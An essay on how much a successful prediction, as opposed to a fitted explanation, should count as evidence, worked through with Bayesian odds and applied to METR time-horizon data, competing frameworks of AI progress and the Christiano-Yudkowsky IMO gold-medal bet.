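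Maher replies to the argument from logic that the reader's evidence can include the fact that the author predicted the result, as well as the result itself. Learning this doesn't change the logical relation between theory and result, but it gives the reader information about the method behind the theory. This position is called weak predictivism, and even many critics accept some form of it. The remaining dispute is over which good quality a successful prediction indicates, and whether a reader could check for that quality directly. Bayesians have a separate difficulty, the problem of old evidence, in explaining how a fact that was already certain can raise any probability.

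Marc Lange's variation on the coin example suggests that a correct prediction sometimes adds little credibility. Suppose the 99 tosses had come out tails, heads, tails, heads and so on, and both the person who predicted the sequence and the person who watched it now say the 100th toss will continue the pattern. Few readers would trust the predictor much more, because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's original example the sequence looked random, so the only sign of an underlying connection was that someone had foreseen it. According to Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz in *Novel Predictions*, Worrall takes Lange's version to show that the order of theory and evidence isn't what matters.

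### Mercury and the question of use

Elie Zahar and Worrall proposed a position between the two camps, in which how strongly evidence supports a theory depends on how the theorist used it. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if people already knew about the evidence.

A fact that was already known can still strongly support a theory that was not adjusted to fit it. The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory implies, and astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. But the usual account is that Einstein did not build the theory around the drift. The correct value follows from the equations together with the Sun's mass, the shape and size of the orbit, and constants physicists had measured in other ways, so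 there was nothing left to adjust.

In his later work, Worrall asks whether the theorist needed the evidence to arrive at the theory, not whether he happened to use it. Einstein knew about Mercury, and nobody can tell what he was thinking, but Worrall's question doesn't require us to know. It also avoids making the support for a theory depend on the theorist's private intentions, which would seem odd. A reader can often tell whether the evidence was needed by looking at the theory's free parameters, the constants that the general theory leaves open.

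Suppose someone accepts that light is a wave but does not know the wavelength of sodium light. She shines the light through two slits and calculates the wavelength from the spacing of the bright and dark bands. Assuming light is a wave, the bands support that wavelength, but they give little support to the wave theory itself, because she used them to set a value the theory left open. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern in a different experiment, that result does support the wave theory.

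Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, have a numerical example. Two rival formulas relate a quantity z to x and y, each with three unknown constants:

z = ax + by + c

z = dx + ey² + f

Three measurements give z = 6 at x = 1 and y = 2, z = 8 at x = 2 and y = 3, and z = 12 at x = 2 and y = 4. Both formulas can fit all three exactly, the first as z = −2x + 4y and the second with d = −6/7, e = 4/7 and f = 32/7. So far the data have only set the constants. A fourth measurement gives z = 10 at x = 3 and y = 4. The first formula gives exactly 10 and the second about 11.1, so this measurement rules out the second formula.

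Some data set the constants and other data test the theory, and this division is neat because the example has no measurement error and treats every version of both formulas as equally likely at the start. Steele and Werndl show that the division does not hold in general. Their real-world example is a climate study of rising humidity between 1973 and 2003. The researchers used the humidity data to estimate how strongly the climate responds to human and natural influences. They then used the same data to argue that natural influences alone could not explain the rise, since a model with only those influences did not fit well whatever value they gave its constant. Standard statistical accounts treat this double use of the evidence as legitimate.

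In the same way, METR's result counts against framework B, the compute account, even if A's author tuned A to fit the result. But it doesn't favour A over a third framework that could also have been tuned to give 1.9, such as one based on better training data. Choosing between those two would require testing other consequences on which they differ.

Worrall does not condemn every theory built to rescue another. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each proposed an unseen planet to explain the deviation. Because Newton's theory was already well supported, the deviation gave them good grounds to believe in the planet, but it gave them no new grounds to believe Newton's theory. Without such independent support, fitting is easy. In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis recounts Worrall's complaint that any core idea can be built into a theory with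 the right consequences. For example, a creationist can fit the fossils by claiming that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them.

### Hitchcock and Sober on overfitting

Free parameters help explain more precisely what can go wrong with accommodation, which means building a framework to fit a known result. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

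Their argument starts from the fact that every set of measurements contains some error, so even a true theory will almost never fit it perfectly. A theorist who keeps adding adjustable constants can get a closer fit than the true theory would, but only by matching the errors. New data will contain different errors, so the theory will predict the new data worse.

Two hypothetical scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, end up with the same data. Penny built her theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicted the rest. Annie had all the data before she started and built her theory to fit it. Should we expect Penny's theory to predict future data better than Annie's?

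Hitchcock and Sober answer that it depends on what the reader can examine. Suppose Penny predicted the result and Annie built her theory to fit it. If they proposed the same theory, its history is irrelevant, because it makes the same forecasts whoever proposed it. If their theories differ but the reader can examine both, a statistical score may be enough to compare them. Akaike's criterion, for example, measures how well a theory fits the data and subtracts a penalty for each adjustable constant. Once the reader has the scores, Penny's prediction adds nothing. Annie may even have an advantage, because she used more data to set her constants.

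But if the reader can see neither the theories nor the methods, Penny's successful prediction is evidence that she was careful. Suppose that half of all theorists overfit. Of 100 theorists in Penny's position, 50 are careful, and perhaps 40 of those predict the second part of the data well, compared with perhaps 10 of the 50 who overfit. A reader who knows only that Penny succeeded should think it 80% likely that she was careful, because 40 of the 50 successful theorists were. Annie's close fit isn't similar evidence of care, because theorists who overfit also get close fits.

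So prediction matters here as evidence of how the theorist worked, and readers need it only when they can't examine that work directly. A close fit doesn't reliably show whether a theorist overfitted. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses some machine-learning models that match noisy training data exactly and still predict well, so a perfect fit alone doesn't show that Annie overfitted.

### Does a successful prediction cure poor accommodation?

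Syrjänen accepts that readers should prefer Penny when everything else is hidden, but doubts that this reveals much about science. He discusses two investment managers, one with a long record of predicting share prices and the other with only a theory that explains past ones. Nearly everyone would choose the first, but the second may be lying about having a theory, and the example leaves out the information that scientists normally publish.

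He then describes a case where the information is public. One geologist works out from established theory that a certain geological event makes an earthquake more likely, and finds that long-term records from around the world agree. Another starts with the records, arrives at the same claim and finds that established theory supports it. Both end up with the same simple claim, records and background theory, so Syrjänen sees no reason to trust the first geologist's claim more. That seems right, because the claim is too simple to hide much fudging and the records are equally good in both cases.

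Douglas and Magnus would resist extending this to harder cases. Formal safeguards against overfitting rest on assumptions, and even an analyst who can see the whole model may not know whether they hold. So they think success on new data is better evidence than a good statistical score. Syrjänen replies that the advantage of prediction is modest and appears only in some circumstances, and that a theorist can often do better by accommodating more data.

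His more damaging argument is that scientists propose many competing theories, and people remember the ones that succeed. Suppose that 500 people publish forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, and each has a 2% chance of being right by luck. About ten will be right, and readers will see only their essays. A successful prediction that nobody singled out in advance is therefore much weaker evidence than Maher's example suggests. This kind of selection can't explain a correct prediction of 99 coin tosses, but almost no AI forecast is that unlikely to be right by luck.

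Syrjänen concludes that philosophers should stop emphasizing novelty and judge what a theory itself predicts, looking for qualities such as specificity and scope. This works well for a public theory with definite consequences, but many AI frameworks are less public than the theories he has in mind. They appear as essays without equations, or come from companies that keep their data private. For these frameworks, a successful prediction may be one of the few things a reader can check.

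### What accommodation has in its favour

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage too, because predictions give scientists a motive to distort the data. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result may invent measurements, drop inconvenient ones or see what she hopes to see. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of electric sparks. More than 40 French scientists reported the same effect, although N-rays do not exist. If a scientist collects the data before anyone has thought of the hypothesis, she cannot have distorted them to fit it.

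Data that are more likely to be accurate give the hypothesis more support. Dellsén uses a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that is itself uncertain:

P(H) = P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not D) × P(not D)

H is the hypothesis and D is the claim that the reported data are accurate. On the right, P(H | D) and P(H | not D) are the reader's earlier probabilities for H if D is true and if it is false, and P(D) is her current confidence in the data. Suppose P(H | D) is 80% and P(H | not D) is 30%. If she is 95% sure that data the hypothesis was built to fit are accurate, she should give H a probability of 77.5%. If she is only 85% sure that data the hypothesis predicted are accurate, she should give H a probability of 72.5%.

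Dellsén does not claim that accommodation is better overall. His calculation assumes that prediction has no advantages of its own in the case at hand, but he thinks it usually has some, and there is no obvious way to tell whether they are larger than those of accommodation. The advantage of accommodation shrinks to almost nothing if the reader collected the data herself, and it may also be small if others can easily check the data. He cites a review of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating or altering data and 14% said that colleagues had done so.

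For AI results, the argument depends on who runs the test. If a company predicts its own model's score and then runs the test itself, it can choose the harness, the number of attempts and which results to publish. Even without any fraud, the choice of harness alone can change a score greatly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A reader has less reason to worry if an independent evaluator runs the test under rules it fixed in advance.

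Dellsén's argument also underrates how freely accommodators can choose their evidence. Someone proposing a new framework can't alter old benchmark scores, but she can choose which of dozens of benchmarks to discuss after seeing which ones fit. Her selection may be misleading even if every score is accurate. Naming the benchmark before the result is known prevents this kind of selection.

### When the reader can't see how a framework was built

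A reader who knows only that a framework's author predicted a result can draw a limited conclusion about the author. Barnes (2008) argues in *The Paradox of Predictivism* that a successful prediction supports the predictor's general credibility in a way that evidence the predictor had already relied on does not. He also argues that it matters how firmly the predictor endorsed the theory beforehand. Someone who committed firmly to a figure near 1.9 should therefore gain more credibility than someone who mentioned it as one of several possibilities.

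A correct forecast is stronger evidence for a framework if it was unlikely to come true without any insight. Anyone can forecast that horizons will keep doubling at the usual rate by extending the trend line, so being right about that hardly distinguishes one framework from another. A forecast of a sharp change in a named measure by a stated date is much harder to get right by luck. It also matters how many forecasts the same person made and how many other people were guessing, because a single success picked from a large pool may be very weak evidence.

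Even an impressively successful prediction may not support the framework's account of causes. Hudson reviews a treatment of the coin example in which Howson and Franklin take the 99 correct predictions as evidence that the subject had reliable advance information about the tosses. Someone could have that information without understanding coins at all. Likewise, an Anthropic employee who predicted METR's figure might have seen the company's internal scores, and the success would then be evidence of that access rather than of a good theory of AI progress. False theories can also predict well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions claims that Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, made impressive novel predictions.

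After a correct prediction, the reader may give more weight to the author's next forecast of the same kind and think it somewhat less likely that the author tuned the framework to the data. To believe the proposed mechanism, the reader needs a correct prediction that follows from the mechanism and that an insider with good numbers, or a careful person extending a trend, would probably have got wrong. If the author later publishes the equations and the data, the reader should examine those directly and rely much less on the earlier correct prediction.

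## How far should one explained result change your mind?

Framework A, in which AI systems speed up AI research, explains METR's result, but Framework B, which ties progress to training compute, does not. To work out how much more a reader should believe A, we need numbers for how plausible each framework was beforehand and how probable each made the result.

Suppose a reader gave A 20% and B 80% before the measurement, and a speed-up this large had a probability of 40% if A is true and 5% if B is true. (These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Out of 100 possible worlds that fit what she knew, A is true in 20, and 8 of those show the speed-up. B is true in the other 80, and 4 of those show it. The reader now knows she is in one of the 12 worlds with a speed-up. A is true in 8 of them, so she should now give A 67%.

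### Odds and bits

The general rule follows from Bayes's theorem. For a result E,

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

and the same holds with B in place of A. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of the result, which is the hardest term to estimate:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds on A are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 5%, which is 8. The posterior odds are therefore 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is again a probability of 67%.

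Evidence is easier to add up in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. A ratio of 8 is three doublings, so the result adds three bits in favor of A. A started two bits behind B, so it is now one bit ahead.

The speed-up made A more probable even though its probability under A was only 40%, so A's supporters should have bet against it too. Its 5% probability under B doesn't mean that B is 95% likely to be false, since the reader still gives B a probability of one third.

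The starting point matters as much as the evidence. A reader who gave A a 1% chance beforehand ends at about 7%, and one who gave it 50% ends at 89%, even if they agree completely about what the result shows.

### Choosing the story afterwards

The reader reaches 67% only if she first gave 20% to A in particular. Suppose she instead gave 20% to the vague idea that something other than compute might speed up progress. That could include better training data, a more efficient way to do reinforcement learning, or training for the skills that the index happens to measure. If there are twenty such explanations and they are equally plausible, each starts with 1%.

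A week after METR's report, somebody publishes A, one of the twenty stories. Its prior odds against B are 1 to 80. The likelihood ratio is still 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 80, or 1 to 10. The evidence is as strong as before, but A started with only a twentieth of the 20%. A reader who gives A the whole 20% has forgotten the other nineteen stories, which is easy to do when she has read only A.

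Other stories may also become more likely. Suppose the speed-up was 40% likely under five of the twenty stories, including A, and 5% likely under the other fifteen. Then each of the five ends at about 6%, while B falls from 80% to 59%. The reader should now be much more confident that something besides compute is at work, but she still shouldn't believe any particular account of what it is.

Nobody can count the stories that people would have told, so twenty is a guess. The stories are also unlikely to be equally plausible. Researchers were discussing feedback from AI to AI research well before METR's report, and a reader might reasonably have given that story half of the 20%. The odds against B would then change from 1:8 to even. This large difference comes entirely from how plausible the reader thinks the story was beforehand, which the reader has to judge after seeing the answer.

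### The price of flexibility

A single framework can also contain many stories. Suppose A has one free parameter, the strength of the feedback, and the possible speed-ups fall into ten bands, each corresponding to one range of strengths. Nothing in A favours one range over another. After METR's report, A's author sets the strength to match the band METR observed. The fitted version gives the result a probability of 100%, while B gave it 5%, so the likelihood ratio seems to be 20. With prior odds of 1 to 4, A's probability would rise to 83%.

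But A did not say beforehand which strength was right. The probability that it gave to the result is an average over all the strengths it allowed, weighted by how plausible each was:

P(E | A) = Σ P(s | A) × P(E | s, A)

Here s is the strength of the feedback. One strength in ten leads to the observed band and the others don't, so the sum is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0, or 10%. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. The correct likelihood ratio of A to B is therefore 10% divided by 5%, or 2, and A's probability ends at 33% instead of 83%. The average is one tenth of the likelihood at the best-fitting strength. That factor of one tenth is called the Occam factor, after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher associated with the preference for simple theories.

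Colin Howson's argument from starting probabilities gives the same answer. The version of A with the right strength starts at 2% and B starts at 80%, so the odds are 1 to 40. Multiplying by the apparent ratio of 20 gives odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. A reader should penalize A's flexibility in either the prior or the likelihood, but not both.

The penalty depends on how many different results the parameter could have matched, not just on the number of parameters. If every strength had led to the same band, the parameter would have added no penalty. Other evidence can also reduce the penalty. Suppose a separate study of researchers' productivity had already narrowed the strength to two of the ten ranges. If one of the two leads to the observed band, the result had a 50% probability under A and the ratio is 10. If neither does, A is refuted. Narrowing the range in advance therefore makes an explanation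 easier to refute, but gives it more support if the result matches.

Karl Popper made a related complaint about the psychoanalysis and Marxist history of his day. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he thought their supporters could adjust them afterwards to explain anything, whereas Einstein's relativity ruled some observations out. In the present example, a framework that could match any of twenty bands equally well gives each of them 5%. That is no better than B, so it gains nothing from any result, however neatly its author explains it. (Popper himself would not have accepted this arithmetic, because he denied that evidence can make a theory probable.)

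The weak point of the calculation is P(s | A), the plausibility of each strength before the result was known. An author who knows the result can claim that a strength near the fitted one was always the natural choice. If she persuades readers that it deserved half the weight, A's ratio rises from 2 to 10. That weight is justified only if the argument for it would have been just as convincing had METR found something else.

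### When a result can't decide

If both frameworks assigned a result a probability of 90%, the likelihood ratio is one and the result does not favor either one, however impressive it is. A and B both imply that AI models will keep improving, so another record benchmark score is hardly evidence for either over the other. If A had assigned the record 95% and B 90%, it would take about thirteen such independent results to add up to one bit of evidence. Supporters of a framework often list successes of this kind without checking whether the rival framework also predicted them.

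Doubt about the measurement also shrinks the ratio. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault in the test would produce a reported speed-up of this size whether or not the speed-up was real. The probability of the report is then 0.95 × 40% + 5% = 43% under A, and 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75% under B. The ratio falls from 8 to 4.4, and the final probability of A is 52% instead of 67%. A small chance of a fault reduces the ratio most when the result would otherwise be nearly impossible under one framework. Even if B had ruled out the speed-up completely, the ratio would have been only 8.6.

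So far, A and B have shared all the probability, so whatever B loses goes to A. That is rarely a sensible way to start. Suppose the reader instead gives 20% to A, 60% to B and 20% to "neither is right", and that the speed-up had a probability of 20% under "neither". Multiplying each share by its likelihood gives 8% for A, 3% for B and 4% for neither, which rescale to 53%, 20% and 27%. Adding the third option leaves the odds between A and B unchanged but makes the reader less confident in A.

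The third option, "neither", matters more when a result is unlikely under both A and B. Suppose the result had a 2% probability under A, 2% under B and 20% under "neither". The odds between A and B wouldn't change, but the probability of "neither" would rise from 20% to 71%. A reader who had considered only A and B would conclude that she had learned nothing.

It is hard to estimate how probable a result would be if neither framework were right, because "neither" is not a theory you can derive predictions from. A rough estimate is still better than leaving this possibility out, which would amount to being certain that one of the two current frameworks is correct.

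### Evidence that everyone already knows

All these calculations depend on how probable the result was under each framework. Someone who reads A after METR's report already knows the result, so for her its probability is one. The philosopher Clark Glymour saw this as a serious problem because known evidence then seems unable to support anything on the Bayesian account (Glymour 1996, *Why I am not a Bayesian*, first published in 1980).

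The difficulty takes two lines of algebra. If P(E) = 1, then P(E | H) = 1 as well, for any hypothesis H that the reader thinks possible. Bayes's theorem then gives

P(H | E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

and the evidence changes nothing. Yet physicists took Einstein's derivation of the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity. Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, whom the blog post *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes, call this "one of the most troubling and persistent challenges" for the Bayesian theory of evidence.

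Howson replied in 1984 by using the probabilities the reader would have had if she had not known E. E would then have been uncertain, so it could raise the probability of H. The worked examples above are calculated this way.

Daniel Garber proposed a different answer in 1983. He dropped the usual Bayesian assumption that people see every logical consequence of what they believe. Einstein knew about Mercury's drift, but he didn't know that his equations gave the right value until he did the calculation. On Garber's view, learning that the theory implied the drift raised Einstein's confidence in it. *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (Kinney, 2019) describes later replies by Sprenger and by Hartmann and Branden Fitelson as more general, since they don't require the hypothesis to strictly imply the evidence.

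The debate between these two approaches is unsettled. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that replies like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem, and that ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. Pregel (2023) objects to a proposal of Sprenger's that combines the two ideas. He argues that a solution must explain how an insight raised the confidence of a scientist who already knew the evidence, and that a calculation for an imaginary scientist who didn't know it cannot do this.

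Pregel's objection concerns the history of a scientist's beliefs. A reader comparing A with B can mostly set it aside and use Howson's method, because she is asking how well each framework accounts for the result, and her certainty that METR reported 1.9 doesn't affect the answer. In practice, though, she must reconstruct what A made probable before the report, unless A's author recorded a forecast.

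Garber's idea is useful when someone first connects a familiar framework to a familiar result. The more surprising the connection is, the more the reader should learn from it. If A has a parameter that can be adjusted to match any speed-up, she already knew that some version of A would imply 1.9, so she learns almost nothing from the derivation. If other evidence had fixed the parameter's value, she would have learned something new from the same derivation.

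### Christiano, Yudkowsky and a gold medal

People in real disputes rarely write down both likelihoods before the result is known. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, did so when they disagreed over whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly.

Christiano expected gradual change. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects, because companies compete to make their systems useful and will not pass up big improvements. He therefore forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought this argument confused gradual progress in the technology with gradual growth in its effects. In their September 2021 debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he pointed out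 that a nuclear pile existed an hour before it became critical but produced hardly any power at that point. He expected the economy to stay on its usual course until an AI crossed some threshold, at which point everyone might die within seconds.

Both men supported their views with comparisons. Christiano cited the Industrial Revolution and the steady improvement of chess programs, and Yudkowsky cited the atomic bomb and the evolution of humans from apes. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that there are so many things to compare AI with that one can get any answer. This is the problem of the twenty stories again. Belief has to be divided among all the possible comparisons, so one that someone picked because it supports their view should get only a small share.

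Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that testable forecasts would be better, but had trouble finding any. Christiano expected steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected steady growth until a sudden end. In the words of the same post, "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Nearly every result of the next few years would therefore have had a likelihood ratio close to one under the two views.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which top school pupils from around the world have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability of a gold medal at 8%, and Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later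 treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem of a contest, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16% to 8%, or two, which is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. If none did, the ratio would be 92% to 84%, which is about an eighth of a bit for Christiano. Gold would be much stronger evidence because both men thought it was unlikely, so Yudkowsky could win the bet without having expected the medal. If Yudkowsky had said 67% and Christiano 33%, gold would still have been one bit for Yudkowsky, but a failure would have been a full bit for Christiano.

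By Yudkowsky's own figures, he had a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, for an expected gain of about 0.05 bits. He would need about twenty such bets to expect to be one bit ahead. Christiano wrote that a larger set of bets would have been better.

He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which is an update of exactly one bit, and the second is slightly larger. Few people commit to an update before they see the result, and doing so makes the result much harder to explain away later.

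In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The president of the IMO confirmed Google's score. OpenAI did not take part officially and had three former medallists grade its answers. A reply under Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

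Yudkowsky had earned his bit, but the details of the result favour him less than the medal alone does. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, the kind Christiano had been most confident an AI would fail. Progress towards the medal had also been fairly gradual. Google's systems had scored 28 points the year before, although Willison notes that they took up to three days on some problems.

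Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were all rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Google's 2024 system had already solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI concludes that the medal showed better reliability but no clearly new ability. If one of the medium problems had been hard instead, the same models might have missed gold, and the evidence would have pointed the other way.

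Christiano had allowed for an easy year when he chose 8%. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote in a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that his main worry had been a traditional theorem-proving program getting lucky with the problems. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics, and the unsolved sixth problem was in combinatorics. But he did not attribute everything to luck, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

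Only part of the bit of evidence from the bet may belong to Yudkowsky's framework. Christiano thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. The bet was a weak test of whether trends continue, because there was hardly a trend to extend, and of whether progress is smooth where many companies compete, because few had invested in proving theorems. He added that Yudkowsky had chosen to challenge him on this question, so it was likely to be one of Christiano's weaker forecasts.

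Another reader of the post had put the chance of gold at 30%. When asked why, the reader cited only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, this forecast scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's and 1.9 bits better than Christiano's. The bits measure how good a forecast was, and a forecast can be good without a framework behind it.

Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won. A commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable, given how little time either man had spent on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much and moved the claim to a footnote.

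The commenter's figure is easy to justify. If there is a 10% chance that the two forecasts express what the frameworks imply, and otherwise both frameworks imply the same 12%, then gold had a probability of 12.4% under Yudkowsky's framework and 11.6% under Christiano's. The ratio is 1.07, or about a tenth of a bit of evidence, so a reader who began with 50% on each framework should end with 52% on Yudkowsky's.

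## How do explanations made after the fact overfit?

An explanation overfits when it matches the noise in the data it was built on. METR's time horizons are a good place to see this because the data are public and cover only a few dozen models, and analysts have explained the same numbers in ways that can't all be right. Several of these explanations have since been tested against new models.

### A curve with a ceiling

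In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(d − m)/s))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and d is the model's release date. The constant γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, s sets how gradually it rises, and m is the date of the inflection, when growth begins to slow. The best fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, which would mean the slowdown had begun eight months before the paper came out. METR had also tried a sigmoid but found an inflection far in the future.

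The sigmoid fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential did. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, was 27.37, against 339.93 for the exponential. Since the horizons are in minutes, the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

The sigmoid also has one more adjustable constant. Akaike's criterion, which Hitchcock and Sober use to compare theories, penalises each constant. If the errors are bell-shaped and equally large for every data point, it is

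AIC = n ln(MSE) + 2k

where n is the number of data points, MSE the mean squared error and k the number of adjustable constants. Lower is better. The term 2k is an estimate of how much the constants flatter the fit on average. The sigmoid, with three constants, scores 15 × ln(27.37) + 6, or about 56. The exponential, with two, scores 15 × ln(339.93) + 4, or about 91.

The sigmoid therefore scores about 36 points better. Half that difference acts as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the odds favor the sigmoid by about 60 million to one. That is 26 bits of evidence, compared with the one bit Yudkowsky assigned to the Olympiad gold medal.

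Ge and colleagues did not do this calculation or make this claim. They said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also warned that they had scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that comparing the errors was unfair because the fits had minimised different quantities.

### What the next models did

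A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve passed close to it. The curve was lower at the inflection, so its ceiling was less than twice that horizon, or about four and a half hours. Refitting the formula to METR's published horizons for the 15 models, with the inflection held at 6 June 2025, again gives an error of about 27, with a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

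The table compares that refit with later measurements. The last column extends METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025.

| Model | METR's estimate | Sigmoid | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | about 2 h 45 min | about 2 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 h | about 3 h | about 3 h |
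| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 h | about 3 h 10 min | about 3 h 30 min |

Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the sigmoid's data, and METR had published its horizon before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared. That result was not decisive, since METR (2026) explained in January that the lower end of its interval for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, lies entirely above the ceiling. (METR tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on a revised set of tasks, but Opus 4.5 scores only about 10% higher on that set, so the change of tasks can't explain the gap.)

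The seven-month exponential undershot just as badly. The two curves hardly differ over these few months, and the sigmoid was a little closer for Opus 4.5. But the growth rate in METR's exponential was too low, which METR could correct by shortening the doubling time. The sigmoid also implied that horizons would never pass three and a half hours. Someone could refit it with a higher ceiling, but a ceiling that has to be raised with every release can't be used to forecast.

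### Why 36 points were worth so little

Much of the sigmoid's advantage came from measuring errors in minutes. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons, so early models hardly count, however badly the curve fits them. A single miss of 71 minutes would account for the exponential's total squared error across the 15 models. The refitted sigmoid gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 18 seconds, while METR estimates about 4 minutes. The sigmoid is wrong by a factor of 13 there, but the error is less than 4 minutes. For GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, the sigmoid gives roughly a tenth of a millisecond.

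METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which counts every doubling equally, and on that scale these misses would be very large. The better scale depends on how the size of the errors changes with the horizon. According to METR, its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so a two-hour horizon may be off by an hour or more, and a four-minute horizon by only a few minutes. Akaike's formula, as used above, assumes errors of the same size in minutes for both. The logarithmic scale therefore suits these data much better, and the choice of scale is probably also why METR's own sigmoid had its inflection so far in the future.

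The comparison was also unfair to the exponential because METR had fitted it to logarithms, while Ge and colleagues scored it in minutes. An exponential fitted directly to the minutes has an error of roughly 90 rather than 340, which cuts the sigmoid's lead from 36 points to about 16.

Even a perfectly fair score would not have made the forecast reliable. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a curve would predict new measurements within the range of the existing data, as if METR could score another set of models released between 2019 and November 2025. A sigmoid is almost indistinguishable from an exponential until it bends. The two curves make different predictions for 2027, and neither the fit nor the penalty contains any information about that year.

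### Two sigmoids instead of one

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a slowdown. They split a model's horizon into a base capability, which comes from model size and training data, and a reasoning capability, which comes from training models to write out their thinking:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning capability each follow a sigmoid curve over model release dates, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and a projected 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as gains in base capability tapered off.

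This is closer to a mechanism than a single curve is, but the data could barely test it. At most one of the 15 models was a non-reasoning model released after 21 November 2024, so there was almost no evidence that base capability was levelling off. The inflection point for reasoning was more than six months after the last data point.

The errors that Ge and colleagues report are also weak evidence about which shape is right. Their model with two sigmoids had a mean squared error of 203.69, and a version with two exponentials had 2,874.67. They took this as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible within their model. But the version with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's when γ₂ is zero. If both fits had minimised the same error, it could not have done worse than METR's curve. Its error was more than eight times as large, probably because Ge and colleagues fitted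 both of their versions to the AI systems' successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored them on horizons in minutes.

The projections of the two-sigmoid model and METR's exponential stay close together until about 3 July 2026. This agreement is not a successful test, because it compares one projection with another. Both projections were too low. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have reached about five hours by that July, but METR had already measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February.

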